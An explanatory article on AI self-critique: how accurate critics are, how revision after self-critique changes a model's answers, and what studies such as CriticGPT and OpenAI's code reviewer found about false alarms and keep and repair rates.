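# Self-critique in AI models: learning from unreliable and contradictory criticism

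## What are signal and noise when a model criticises its own answer?

In self-critique, a language model examines an answer it has just written, called the draft, and then tries to improve it. A critique is a judgement of the draft, given in words, as a score or both. The critic is whatever produces the critique, which may be the same model, another model, a program or a person. Strictly, the term self-critique applies only when the model that wrote the draft also judges it, without outside information. Test runs, proof checkers and known answers are external checks because their evidence does not come from the model's own judgement.

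*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) surveyed early methods for correcting invented facts, faulty reasoning, harmful text and broken code. It described a loop with three roles and compared it to medicine. The language model is the patient, the critic makes the diagnosis, and a refiner, which may be the same model, provides the treatment. A critique, like a diagnosis, can be wrong. The signal in a critique is the part that depends on whether the draft is right, and the noise is everything else.

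### One draft, two critiques

The sum 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 is an item from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), a study of training with faulty critics. Suppose a model drafts a solution in two steps. Step 1 is 332.419 − 993.538 = −661.119, which is right. Step 2 is −661.119 + 740.756 = 89.637, which is ten too high.

The model produces two critiques of its draft. The first proposes changing the result of step 2 to 79.637. The second proposes changing the sign in step 1, so that the difference is +661.119 instead of −661.119. Following the first critique gives the correct answer. Following the second, and adding correctly from there, gives 1401.875, which is much further off than the draft. The model cannot follow both, because the first critique takes −661.119 as correct.

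Both critiques correctly reject the draft, and they differ only in their text. Pan and colleagues note that a score is easy to use in training but gives little information about what to fix, while text can identify the flaw. However, text can also describe a flaw that doesn't exist, which a score cannot do.

### Using a critique once, or training on it

A critique can change one answer without changing the model, as in the example "Step 3 has an error; try dividing by 2, not 4" from *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). Training changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine how it responds to everything. The same critique can be used for both. In another example from the survey, a coding agent writes a patch for a software fault, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises the patch. Later, its developers collect the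 successful and failed attempts and train the model on them. A mistaken critique during revision spoils one patch, or several if the agent stores the lesson in a memory, but during training it can affect every patch the model writes from then on.

Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which a system makes attempts, receives a number called the reward for each, and shifts towards whatever scored higher. Here the reward usually comes from a critic. The policy is the model viewed as a set of probabilities, one for each answer it might write to a given question. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities without requiring anyone to show the model a correct solution.

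*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks one training step into four parts: sample, score, compare and update. For the sum above, the model might write four solutions, ending in 79.637, 89.637, 79.637 and 1401.875. A perfect critic scores them 1, 0, 1 and 0. The average is 0.5, so the two correct solutions are above average and the two wrong ones are below. The update makes the correct solutions slightly more probable and the wrong ones slightly less. The best-known procedure like this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). When the score comes from an automatic check, such as a comparison with an answer key, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

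This procedure compares each solution's score with the group average, so the model learns nothing from a question if all four solutions receive the same score. This happens when the question is too easy or too hard. If the model never produces a correct solution, even a perfect critic has nothing to reward.

### False alarms, misses and Youden's J

A critic that only accepts or rejects can produce four outcomes. Papers on reward errors name these outcomes by treating an accepted answer as a "positive". This is easy to get backwards, because a positive result on a medical test means the test found something wrong.

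| | Critic accepts | Critic rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Correct acceptance ("true positive") | False alarm ("false negative") |
| **Answer is wrong** | Miss ("false positive") | Correct rejection ("true negative") |

The false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that the critic rejects. The miss rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A written critique can also raise a false alarm while correctly rejecting an answer. The objection to step 1 was a false alarm of this kind, because the answer was wrong but the reported flaw did not exist.

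What counts as "right" depends on what the designer wants. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, note that a correct final answer reached through bad steps is fine if the designer cares only about the answer. If the designer wants valid reasoning, a critique that accepts the answer has missed an error.

Youden's J, which Rad and colleagues trace to a 1950 paper by the statistician Youden, is one minus the false-alarm rate minus the miss rate. Suppose a critic sees 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and rejects 20 of the right ones and accepts 30 of the wrong ones. Then J is 1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5. J is also the share of right answers the critic accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, here 80% minus 30%, and this gap is the signal. A perfect critic has a J of 1. A critic that tosses a coin has a J of 0, and so does one that accepts everything,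 even if 90% of the answers are right and its verdicts are therefore correct 90% of the time. If J is below zero, the critic accepts wrong answers more readily than right ones. Reversing its verdicts would make it useful, but somebody would first have to compare them with an external check to know that they should be reversed.

The gap matters because training compares each solution with the others in its group. Suppose the critic raises a false alarm on one of the two correct solutions above. The scores become 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the update makes a correct solution less likely. If the critic instead missed the error in 1401.875, the update would make a wrong solution more likely. General leniency largely cancels out, since a bonus that every solution is equally likely to receive raises none of them above the average. On average, only the difference in how the critic treats right and wrong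 answers remains. Rad and colleagues find that, at least when errors are random, the sign of this difference determines whether training improves the model or makes it worse.

J leaves out two things that matter when a model decides whether to revise. The first is the kind of error the critic makes. A critic that rejects half of all right answers and misses no wrong ones has the same J as one that never raises a false alarm but misses half of the wrong answers. The second is how many drafts were right to begin with. A critic that rejects 20% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones also has a J of 0.5. If 800 of 1,000 drafts are right, it will reject 160 right ones and 140 wrong ones, so more than half of its rejections are false alarms. If 950 are right, it will reject 190 right ones and 35 wrong ones, so about five rejections in six are mistaken. The share of false alarms rises because a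 model that drafts better leaves fewer real errors to find, even though the critic's error rates stay the same.

### Random, systematic and shared errors

Two critics with the same J can affect training very differently, depending on which answers they misjudge. Egashira and colleagues call an error random when its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. The model cannot learn to cause such errors, because nothing else about the question or the answer makes them more likely. The researchers create them by flipping a fixed share of the critic's verdicts at random.

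A systematic error is tied to some feature of the question or answer. Gupta and Joshi mention a checker that compares strings of characters and may therefore reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". They also mention language model judges that have approved a response consisting of a single colon. Egashira and colleagues deliberately built such faults into their critics. One version rejected correct answers that used a particular formatting mark, another accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the true value, and another accepted any answer containing a chosen word.

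"Random" has a stricter meaning here than in everyday usage, so a critic that errs more often on hard questions is not making random errors, even if nobody could predict which hard question it will get wrong next. Random error rates stay the same while the model trains, but systematic ones can change, because the feature that triggers the errors may become more or less common in the model's answers. A J measured on the model's answers from before training therefore remains accurate for the whole run if the critic's errors are random, but perhaps only for the start of it if they are systematic.

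Critics share errors when they tend to be wrong about the same answers, which a single critic's error rates can't show. Suppose nine critics each give the wrong verdict 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only about 2% of the time. If they always err together, the vote is wrong 20% of the time, and the other eight critics add nothing to the first. Real panels fall between these extremes, apparently closer to the second. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models, used as judges, provided about as much information as two independent votes.

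Self-critique is especially difficult because the model can repeat its own errors when it checks the draft. A second attempt at the addition will probably expose 89.637 as wrong if the model wrote it through a chance slip. But if the model reliably mishandles that kind of subtraction, it will make the same mistake while checking and approve the draft. Tayal and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the writer, and that internal feedback cannot supply a fact the model lacks.

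### A critique is also a conjecture

Karl Popper argued in 1934 that observations can refute a general theory but never prove it. A single black swan contradicts the claim that all swans are white, however many white ones people have seen. So a scientific theory is always a conjecture, which scientists keep for as long as it survives serious attempts to refute it. A model can treat its own draft as the same kind of conjecture.

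Popper thought, though, that a few stray observations would hardly lead anyone to give up a theory. He held that only a reproducible effect refutes it, and that the claim that such an effect exists is a further hypothesis, which has to pass its own tests. He also thought that a person who rejects a scientific statement should put forward a contrary assertion and explain how to test it, rather than rely on strong feelings of doubt.

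The objection to step 2 meets that standard, since it names a step and gives a different value that anyone can confirm with a calculator. The objection to step 1 is wrong, but it also meets the standard because the error takes seconds to find. Since 993.538 is larger than 332.419, the difference must be negative. A critique reading "this solution seems unreliable" would be harder to deal with than either, because it contains nothing to test.

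Asking the critic several times and keeping the objections that recur filters out random errors, but systematic errors recur too. Repetition therefore shows only that the critic is consistent. By a reproducible effect, Popper meant one that other people could reproduce by following the instructions. The nearest equivalent here is checking the result by a second method, such as a calculator or a test run.

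The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that nobody derives a prediction from one hypothesis alone. The derivation also uses background theories and assumptions about the instruments, so when the prediction fails, the physicist learns only that at least one of these hypotheses, theories or assumptions is wrong. For example, Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault measured the speeds and found the reverse. Duhem took this to show that the system as a whole was wrong, but not which of its assumptions was at fault, and he thought physicists could have rebuilt a projectile theory to fit the result if they had wanted to. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who must infer the location of an illness from symptoms of the whole body, rather than a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart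 and inspect each wheel. As the philosopher Milena Ivanova explains, Duhem held that scientists have no rule for deciding which part to revise and in the end rely on intuition.

Suppose an external check reports only that 89.637 does not match the answer key. The fault may lie in step 1 or step 2, in how the model copied the question, or in the key. Finding the fault in a sum is easy because anyone can recompute the steps one at a time, but this is much harder in a large program. As Tayal and colleagues describe, in practice a model can receive an accurate error report from a tool and still blame the wrong cause.

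A critique makes a claim that can be false even when something is wrong with the draft, so it should be checked as the draft is. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure for models that act through software tools. Before an action that changes anything, the model predicts what the action should achieve and lists specific ways the action could be wrong. It must finalise this list before looking for evidence, so that it can't limit itself to suspicions it expects to resolve easily. It then gathers evidence using only steps that change nothing. For example, an agent asked to split a dinner bill might confirm the amount and the guest list but overlook a message in which one guest cancelled. If it had listed a suspicion about who actually came, it would check the messages. The model must mark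 every suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or impossible to settle before acting, and a single confirmed suspicion stops the action.

The procedure completed 84.7% of 417 difficult tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday applications. The same agent completed 58.4% without any verification, and the best published figure for a rival method was 69.8%. These results are for the whole procedure, so they do not show how much of the gain came from raising suspicions and how much from testing them. The procedure also goes beyond strict self-critique, because the model raises the suspicions itself but settles them with evidence from the applications.

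*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) applies similar reasoning to questions whose answers nobody can look up. It calls an answer critique-resilient if a given set of critics, within a fixed budget, produces no objection that a verifier finds valid. Invalid objections don't count against the answer, but whether it qualifies depends on the critics. If the only critic is the model that produced 89.637, and it makes the same mistake whenever it redoes the subtraction, then 89.637 is critique-resilient even though it is wrong.

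## Does revising after self-critique make answers better?

Revising an answer after self-critique can correct it or make it wrong. The keep rate is the chance that a right answer stays right after revision, and the repair rate is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. Both depend on the critique and on how the model uses it. Neither rate can be worked out from the change in accuracy alone. If accuracy rises by two points, the model may have repaired two answers in every hundred and spoiled none, or repaired twelve and spoiled ten.

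### The early dispute

In 2023 Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, in which a model writes a draft, criticises it, rewrites it, and repeats the last two steps. The model gets no training for this, only different instructions at each step. In one example, a user mentions an interest in table tennis and the model replies that it must be a great way to socialise and stay active. The model then criticises this reply for containing nothing about table tennis or how to play it. In its new reply, it mentions quick reflexes and asks whether the user has played before.

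Madaan and colleagues reported large gains on tasks like this one, where a judge picks the reply it prefers, and only small gains on mathematical reasoning. This is not very surprising, because almost any reply can be made fuller or friendlier, so a critic that always asks for more will often improve it. But a correct answer to a math problem can't be made more correct, and a critic that always finds fault will damage it.

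*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) covers only reasoning. The models answered a question, reviewed their answer, and then answered again with the review in the prompt. Earlier studies had reported big improvements from this procedure, but they had used the answer key to stop revision once an answer was correct. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without the key on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge).

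| Model and test | Draft | Revised, with answer key | One revision, no key | Two revisions, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

Accuracy rose in every row with the key and fell in every row without it, halving for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in that test often sound relevant, so a request to look for problems leads the model to choose one of them. The wording of the request affected how far accuracy fell. On GSM8K, the accuracy of Llama-2, an older open model, fell from 62.0% to 43.5% when the request said that the answer might be right or wrong and asked for serious problems. It fell only to 58.0% when the request was to verify the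 answer and explain. None of the wordings they tried raised accuracy.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, later used the GPT-4 totals to work out how many individual answers could have changed. GPT-4 had 191 of 200 GSM8K answers right before revision and 183 after one round. Only nine answers were wrong at first, so it corrected between 0 and 9 answers and spoiled between 8 and 17. It therefore kept between 91% and 96% of its right answers, but could have corrected anywhere from none to all of its wrong ones. When the answer key was used to keep right answers from being changed, the total rose to 195, so GPT-4 must have corrected exactly four.

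Huang and colleagues also rechecked a Self-Refine task in which the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The original instructions did not clearly require all of them, but the critique step had the model identify any that were missing. Revision raised coverage from 44.0% to 67.0% in the original experiment. When Huang and colleagues added the word "ALL" to the first instruction, GPT-3.5's drafts already covered 81.8% of the concepts, and revision lowered coverage to 75.1%. Much of the apparent self-correction in the original experiment therefore came from clarifying the task during critique.

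*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed work up to May 2024 and found both problems throughout the field. It checked whether each study's method could be used in practice, which rules out consulting the answer key, and whether the first draft was as good as the model could make it with the same information. A system that searches the web only when revising fails the second test because it could have searched before drafting, but one that revises a program after running it passes because the program had to be written first.

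After this sorting, Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets a model improve its best drafts on general tasks, except on tasks that suit the method unusually well, such as questions with several answers that the model can check one at a time. Revision did work with reliable external checks, and after training on large amounts of data. It was unclear whether revision beats other uses of the same effort, because few studies had compared it with a strong alternative.

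### The arithmetic of revision

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. If its keep rate is 0.90, then 630 of those stay right after revision. If its repair rate is 0.30, then 90 of the 300 wrong answers become right. It now has 720. Written generally:

new accuracy = accuracy × keep rate + (1 − accuracy) × repair rate

For a single round this is bookkeeping, and it holds for any set of answers whatever caused the changes. It turns into a prediction once somebody assumes that both rates stay the same in later rounds. A second round then keeps 648 of the 720 right answers and repairs 84 of the 280 wrong ones, for a total of 732. The gains shrink because each round leaves more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair. Accuracy stops moving when the two flows are equal:

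accuracy × (1 − keep rate) = (1 − accuracy) × repair rate

Solving this for accuracy gives the limit:

limit = repair rate ÷ (1 − keep rate + repair rate)

Here that is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. The formula does not include starting accuracy, so a model that starts above 0.75 with the same two rates eventually falls to that level. If it starts with 850 right answers out of 1,000, it keeps 765 and corrects 45 wrong ones, which leaves 810 right.

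| Rounds of revision | Starting at 0.70 | Starting at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.850 |
| 1 | 0.720 | 0.810 |
| 2 | 0.732 | 0.786 |
| 3 | 0.739 | 0.772 |
| 5 | 0.746 | 0.758 |

Each round multiplies the distance to the limit by the keep rate minus the repair rate, in this case 0.6. After t rounds:

accuracy = limit − (keep rate − repair rate)^t × (limit − starting accuracy)

So revision helps a model that starts below its limit and harms one that starts above it. The same condition can be written as a comparison of rates:

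repair rate ÷ (1 − keep rate) > accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy)

The right-hand side rises steeply with accuracy, and Reitich points out that it is 3 at 75% and 19 at 95%. A model that is right 95% of the time therefore can't break even if it spoils more than one right answer in 19, even when it repairs every mistake. GPT-4's GSM8K drafts were 95.5% right, which left very little room for revision to improve them. With the answer key, the keep rate is 1, so the limit is also 1, provided the model repairs anything at all. Results obtained with the key are therefore weak evidence of how well revision works without it.

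### Do the rates stay constant?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this recurrence and its limit, and tested them on eight models and eight datasets covering mathematics, code, instruction-following and general knowledge. Five were small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, such as Llama3-8B, and the other three were Qwen-Max, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. The team measured the starting accuracy and the two rates from a single round, used these to draw the predicted curve, and then let the models revise for five rounds.

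Measured accuracy followed the predicted curves closely and approached the predicted limit without passing it. When Yang and colleagues set the starting accuracy artificially high or low, it still converged to the same value. This is fairly good evidence that the recurrence describes repeated revision by models of that generation. It is weaker evidence about critique, because the models never wrote critiques. The researchers showed each model its last answer and asked the question again.

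A model can also correct some wrong answers by ignoring its draft and answering again. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a 90% chance of success on each attempt, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. Accuracy is 60% on both attempts, but even without any critique, the model corrects 37.5% of its wrong answers on the second attempt and again answers correctly on 75% of the questions it first got right. Corrections made after self-critique are therefore evidence that critique helps only to the extent that they exceed those from simply answering again.

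Assuming constant rates also means ignoring differences between questions. Suppose a model has 300 wrong drafts, and in each round it has a 60% chance of repairing each draft in one half and no chance of repairing those in the other. The first round repairs 90 drafts, a rate of 30%. That leaves 60 repairable drafts and 150 that the model can't repair, so the second round repairs 36 of 210, or about 17%. A forecast based on the first round would be too optimistic. Yang and colleagues found the rates steady enough for their purposes, but *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (2026), which had GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly repair their own programs, found that recovery depends overwhelmingly on the task.

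The two rates also depend on the prompt and the mixture of questions, not just the model. Reitich asked Llama 3.2, a small open model, to revise 357 working programs it had written, and it broke 28. When the request also included material from another model, Mistral, it broke 100, so the keep rate fell from 92% to 72% although the drafts and the core instruction were the same. Reitich also estimated the rates on arithmetic problems of mixed depth and used them to predict results at each depth. The predictions were off by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with less than 4 when each depth had its own rates. Rates measured on one mixture of questions should probably be measured again before being used for another.

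In April 2026 Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, independently arrived at the same threshold and applied it to seven models, some of them much newer. They used GSM8K, the harder mathematics set MATH, and StrategyQA, a reasoning test. Revision helped or did no harm only in models that changed fewer than 0.5% of their right answers to wrong ones. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points in accuracy, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, o4-mini stayed level, and GPT-5 lost accuracy.

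The break-even threshold makes a boundary as strict as 0.5% plausible for strong models. At 95% accuracy, a model that spoils 0.5% of its right answers must fix 9.5% of its wrong ones to break even, and one that spoils 2% must fix 38%. But the exact figure of 0.5% comes from these models and tests, and a model with weaker drafts can spoil many more right answers and still break even.

Liu and Meng also lowered the rate deliberately, by telling GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, to verify its answer before changing anything. The share of right answers it changed to wrong ones fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. (At 2% a round, a loss that large takes several rounds.) The same instruction made almost no difference to models that already spoiled very few right answers. This is better evidence than a comparison between models, since only the instruction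 changed. But caution alone gained little, because the model corrected hardly any of its wrong answers. Liu and Meng think that getting a model to correct more of them probably requires training.

### Newer models and easier checks

The most favourable recent results come from tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models or model families without tools or answer keys. One task was SAT, in which the model must assign true or false to each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true. Finding such an assignment can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula clause by clause. They also used BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test.

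Stav and colleagues report the share of all questions whose answers changed in each direction. Dividing those shares by the shares of right and wrong drafts gives the keep and repair rates.

| Model and test | Accuracy before and after | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Keep rate | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% → 93.6% | 0.0% | 17.9% | 100% | 74% |
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% → 65.0% | 2.1% | 32.5% | 94% | 50% |
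| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% → 34.5% | 13.3% | 12.8% | 62% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% → 85.1% | 2.9% | 4.0% | 97% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 13.5% → 20.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 37% | 17% |

When revising its SAT answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected nearly three quarters of the wrong ones and kept all the right ones. On the BBEH questions, about a quarter of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These changes nearly cancelled out, so accuracy only moved from 35.0% to 34.5%.

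Revision made 63% of DeepSeek V3.1's right answers wrong, but its accuracy still rose by 6.5 points because only 13.5% of its answers were right to begin with. If revision spoiled right answers and corrected wrong ones at the same rates, a model that started at 50% would fall to about 27%. Some of the corrections may also have been lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple-choice. The gain therefore isn't good evidence that DeepSeek V3.1 can tell which of its answers are wrong.

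Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easy the answers to each BBEH task are to verify, and revision tended to help more on the tasks rated easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). They also report that in Codenames, a word game where one clue has to point to several words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score dropped from 0.99 to 0.89.

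The strongest models gain little from revision. Gemini 3 Pro Preview solved 97% of the SAT problems at the first attempt and all of them after revision, but its one-point gain on the BBEH multiple-choice questions could have been due to chance. Stav and colleagues think that such a model may already correct itself while reasoning towards its first answer, leaving less for a separate revision to fix. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark covering commonsense reasoning, mathematics and code, also found that correction methods gave reasoning models limited gains and took a lot of time. It found that asking a model to work step by step was competitive with these methods in both accuracy and efficiency.

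Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview are among the most capable models in these experiments, but both are older than the best models of December 2026. The newer models may well have higher repair rates, but they also need higher rates for revision to improve their accuracy, because they start with fewer wrong answers to fix.

### Revision or fresh answers?

Critiquing and revising an answer takes two more calls to the model. Those calls could instead produce two more independent answers, with a majority vote choosing among the three, a method called self-consistency. Huang and colleagues tested both methods with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, using three calls for each. Critique and revision lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 75.1%, while voting raised it from 76.7% to 82.5%. The two experiments used different releases of GPT-3.5, but that is unlikely to explain the seven-point gap between the final scores.

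Huang and colleagues found the same with debate, where several copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own. Three copies wrote nine responses in total and reached 83.0% after two rounds of revision, while a plain vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. They concluded that debate had worked as an indirect form of voting and that the criticism had no visible benefit.

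Voting needs answers that can match exactly, which essays and long programs rarely do, and it fails whenever the model's most common answer is wrong. Further samples also tend to repeat earlier ones. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) grouped solutions to a set of competition problems by similarity of wording. Two samples per problem fell into about 1.2 groups on average, and 32 samples fell into only about 2.5.

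Their remedy combines the two approaches. The model writes eight solutions, revises each over four rounds, and then takes a vote. In each round it continues or rewrites the solution, criticises the result, and corrects it. They tested this on five mathematics benchmarks with four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all far weaker than current leading models. Compared with a plain vote over eight solutions, average accuracy rose from 13.2% to 25.7% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 39.0% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

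Bilal and colleagues then removed the critique and left the rewriting in place.

| Average over five benchmarks | Vote over eight solutions | Rewriting without critique | Rewriting with critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2% | 21.9% | 25.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0% | 42.7% | 44.6% |

About two thirds of the improvement in both models came without any written critique. Rewriting may give a small model more chances to finish a solution properly. The critique added between two and four points on average, but removing it also removes one of the three calls in each round, so some of that difference could come from extra computation. Several of the benchmarks are also tiny. One question is worth 2.5 points on the AMC set and 3.3 points on each of the two AIME sets, so the smaller model's rise from 0% to 6.7% on AIME25 means it solved two more problems.

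The experiment does not quite make the comparison with resampling that the paper's title implies. Generating eight solutions and putting each through four rounds of three calls takes 104 calls, while the plain vote used eight. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the number of starting solutions and not the computation. They found that samples repeat themselves, which suggests that a vote over 104 solutions would gain less than one might hope, but similar wording is an indirect measure of whether more samples would produce a right answer. These results don't show which method would do better with the same number of calls.

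For some models, in some rounds, the correction step changed more right answers to wrong ones than it corrected. Final accuracy could still rise, because the final answer was chosen by a vote across solutions and isolated mistakes were outvoted. On one geometry problem, five of the eight solutions ended at the correct answer, 28 degrees. Another solution had reached 28 degrees in the second and third rounds but lost it in the fourth, when the critique missed a new error. The three wrong answers were all different, and 28 degrees still won the vote.

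Bilal and colleagues present another of the eight solutions to this problem as a success for critique. The model had reached 28 degrees by misusing a theorem about exterior angles. The critique rightly objected to the reasoning, but it proposed the equation 124 + x + 90 = 180, which makes the angle negative. The model ignored the equation, rebuilt its argument and got 28 degrees again. A count of changed answers would miss this episode, because the answer was correct both before and after the critique.

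Revision works better when a sound external verifier checks the answers, because the model can keep trying until one passes. Stechly et al. (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, found that performance on reasoning and planning tasks collapsed when the model criticised itself and improved greatly when a sound verifier judged its answers. Simply prompting the model again after each rejection kept most of the benefit of more elaborate feedback, so explaining what had gone wrong added comparatively little in those tasks.

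## How often are a model's criticisms wrong, and can they be checked?

Most drafts can't be checked by a reliable external verifier, so whoever receives a critique usually has to decide how much to trust it. As a model's drafts improve, a smaller share of the problems its critic flags are real, even if the critic's error rates stay the same.

A critic that flags 70% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, for example, has a J of 0.4. If the model gets 80% of its answers right, about 37% of the critic's flags are correct, and if it gets 95% right, only about 11% are. Written generally, with the catch rate as one minus the miss rate:

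share of flags that are correct = (1 − accuracy) × catch rate ÷ [(1 − accuracy) × catch rate + accuracy × false-alarm rate]

Most of a critic's flags are correct only if the model's accuracy is below the catch rate divided by the sum of the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. For this critic the threshold is 70%, so if the model is more accurate than that, most flags will be wrong, even though the critic's J is positive. The flags still carry information. At 80% accuracy, a flag raises the chance that an answer is wrong from 20% to 37%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 10%. That is enough to decide which answers to check again, but not to justify changing every flagged answer.

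Gupta and Joshi collect error rates for real critics. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one language model missed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a model built to score mathematical answers, missed 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. The wrong answers in its test were artificially corrupted solutions. The last two columns of the table below apply the formula to these rates.

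| Critic | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | J | Correct flags at 80% accuracy | Correct flags at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 70% | 30% | 0.40 | 37% | 11% |
| Language model on MATH-500 | 66% | 16% | 0.50 | 51% | 18% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 98% | 39% | 0.59 | 38% | 12% |

AceMath-7B-RM has the highest J, but its flags are correct less often than those of the MATH-500 critic. When right answers greatly outnumber wrong ones, the share of flags that are correct depends more on the false-alarm rate than on the catch rate. These figures measure only whether a critic's verdicts are correct. The share of written objections that are correct must be lower, because a critic can reject a wrong answer for a flaw that isn't there.

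### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, June 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to write critiques of code. Nobody has a full list of the bugs in ordinary code, so people rating a critique may not notice what it missed or invented. OpenAI therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The contractors were also supposed to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT by reinforcement learning.

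CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries. On bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's in 63% of comparisons. But an earlier human reviewer had already found those bugs, so this test is weak evidence about bugs that people tend to overlook.

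CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. In one example, it reviewed a function that was supposed to open only files inside a directory called "/safedir". It correctly objected that the code checked only how the file's path began, so a directory with a similar name would pass. It then complained that the function opened files only for reading, though the user only needed to read them. When contractors edited CriticGPT's comments, the results contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own critiques, partly because the contractors often deleted comments.

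OpenAI could adjust how much CriticGPT objected to. For each piece of code, a search procedure generated 28 candidate critiques and made the model quote a passage from the code before each comment. It then chose the critique with the highest value of:

reward model's score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

A larger bonus favoured longer critiques, which found more of the real bugs but also contained more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which bonus size would be best for training other models, because collecting data and training separately for each size was too expensive.

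They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer checked the answer with the critique in hand. In 24% of these cases, the second reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who worked without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The critic's objections therefore pointed to bad answers about four times as often as chance would, but about three quarters of them did not lead to a much lower rating, as the base-rate calculation predicts when few answers are bad. The true gain may be somewhat smaller than fourfold, because a confident critique can persuade a reviewer even when it is wrong.

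### OpenAI's code reviewer

By December 2025 OpenAI was using a much more capable reviewer in its daily work. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they deliberately let it miss some bugs in order to reduce false alarms, because engineers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They wanted it to make the comments with the highest expected value:

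value = chance of being correct × cost saved − cost of checking − chance of being wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an engineer 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is then worth making if it has at least a 29% chance of being correct. The critic in the worked example would save about six minutes per comment on code that is right 80% of the time, and waste about 12 minutes per comment on code that is right 95% of the time. Some correct comments save almost no time. Trębacz and colleagues mention a spelling mistake in a personal research notebook, which may not be worth anyone's attention.

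CriticGPT's search could find more real bugs only by also reporting more invented ones. GPT-5, the newer reviewer, improved on both counts because it had better evidence. With only the changed lines, it found many important problems but raised many false alarms. Once it could read the whole code base and run the code, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved it further.

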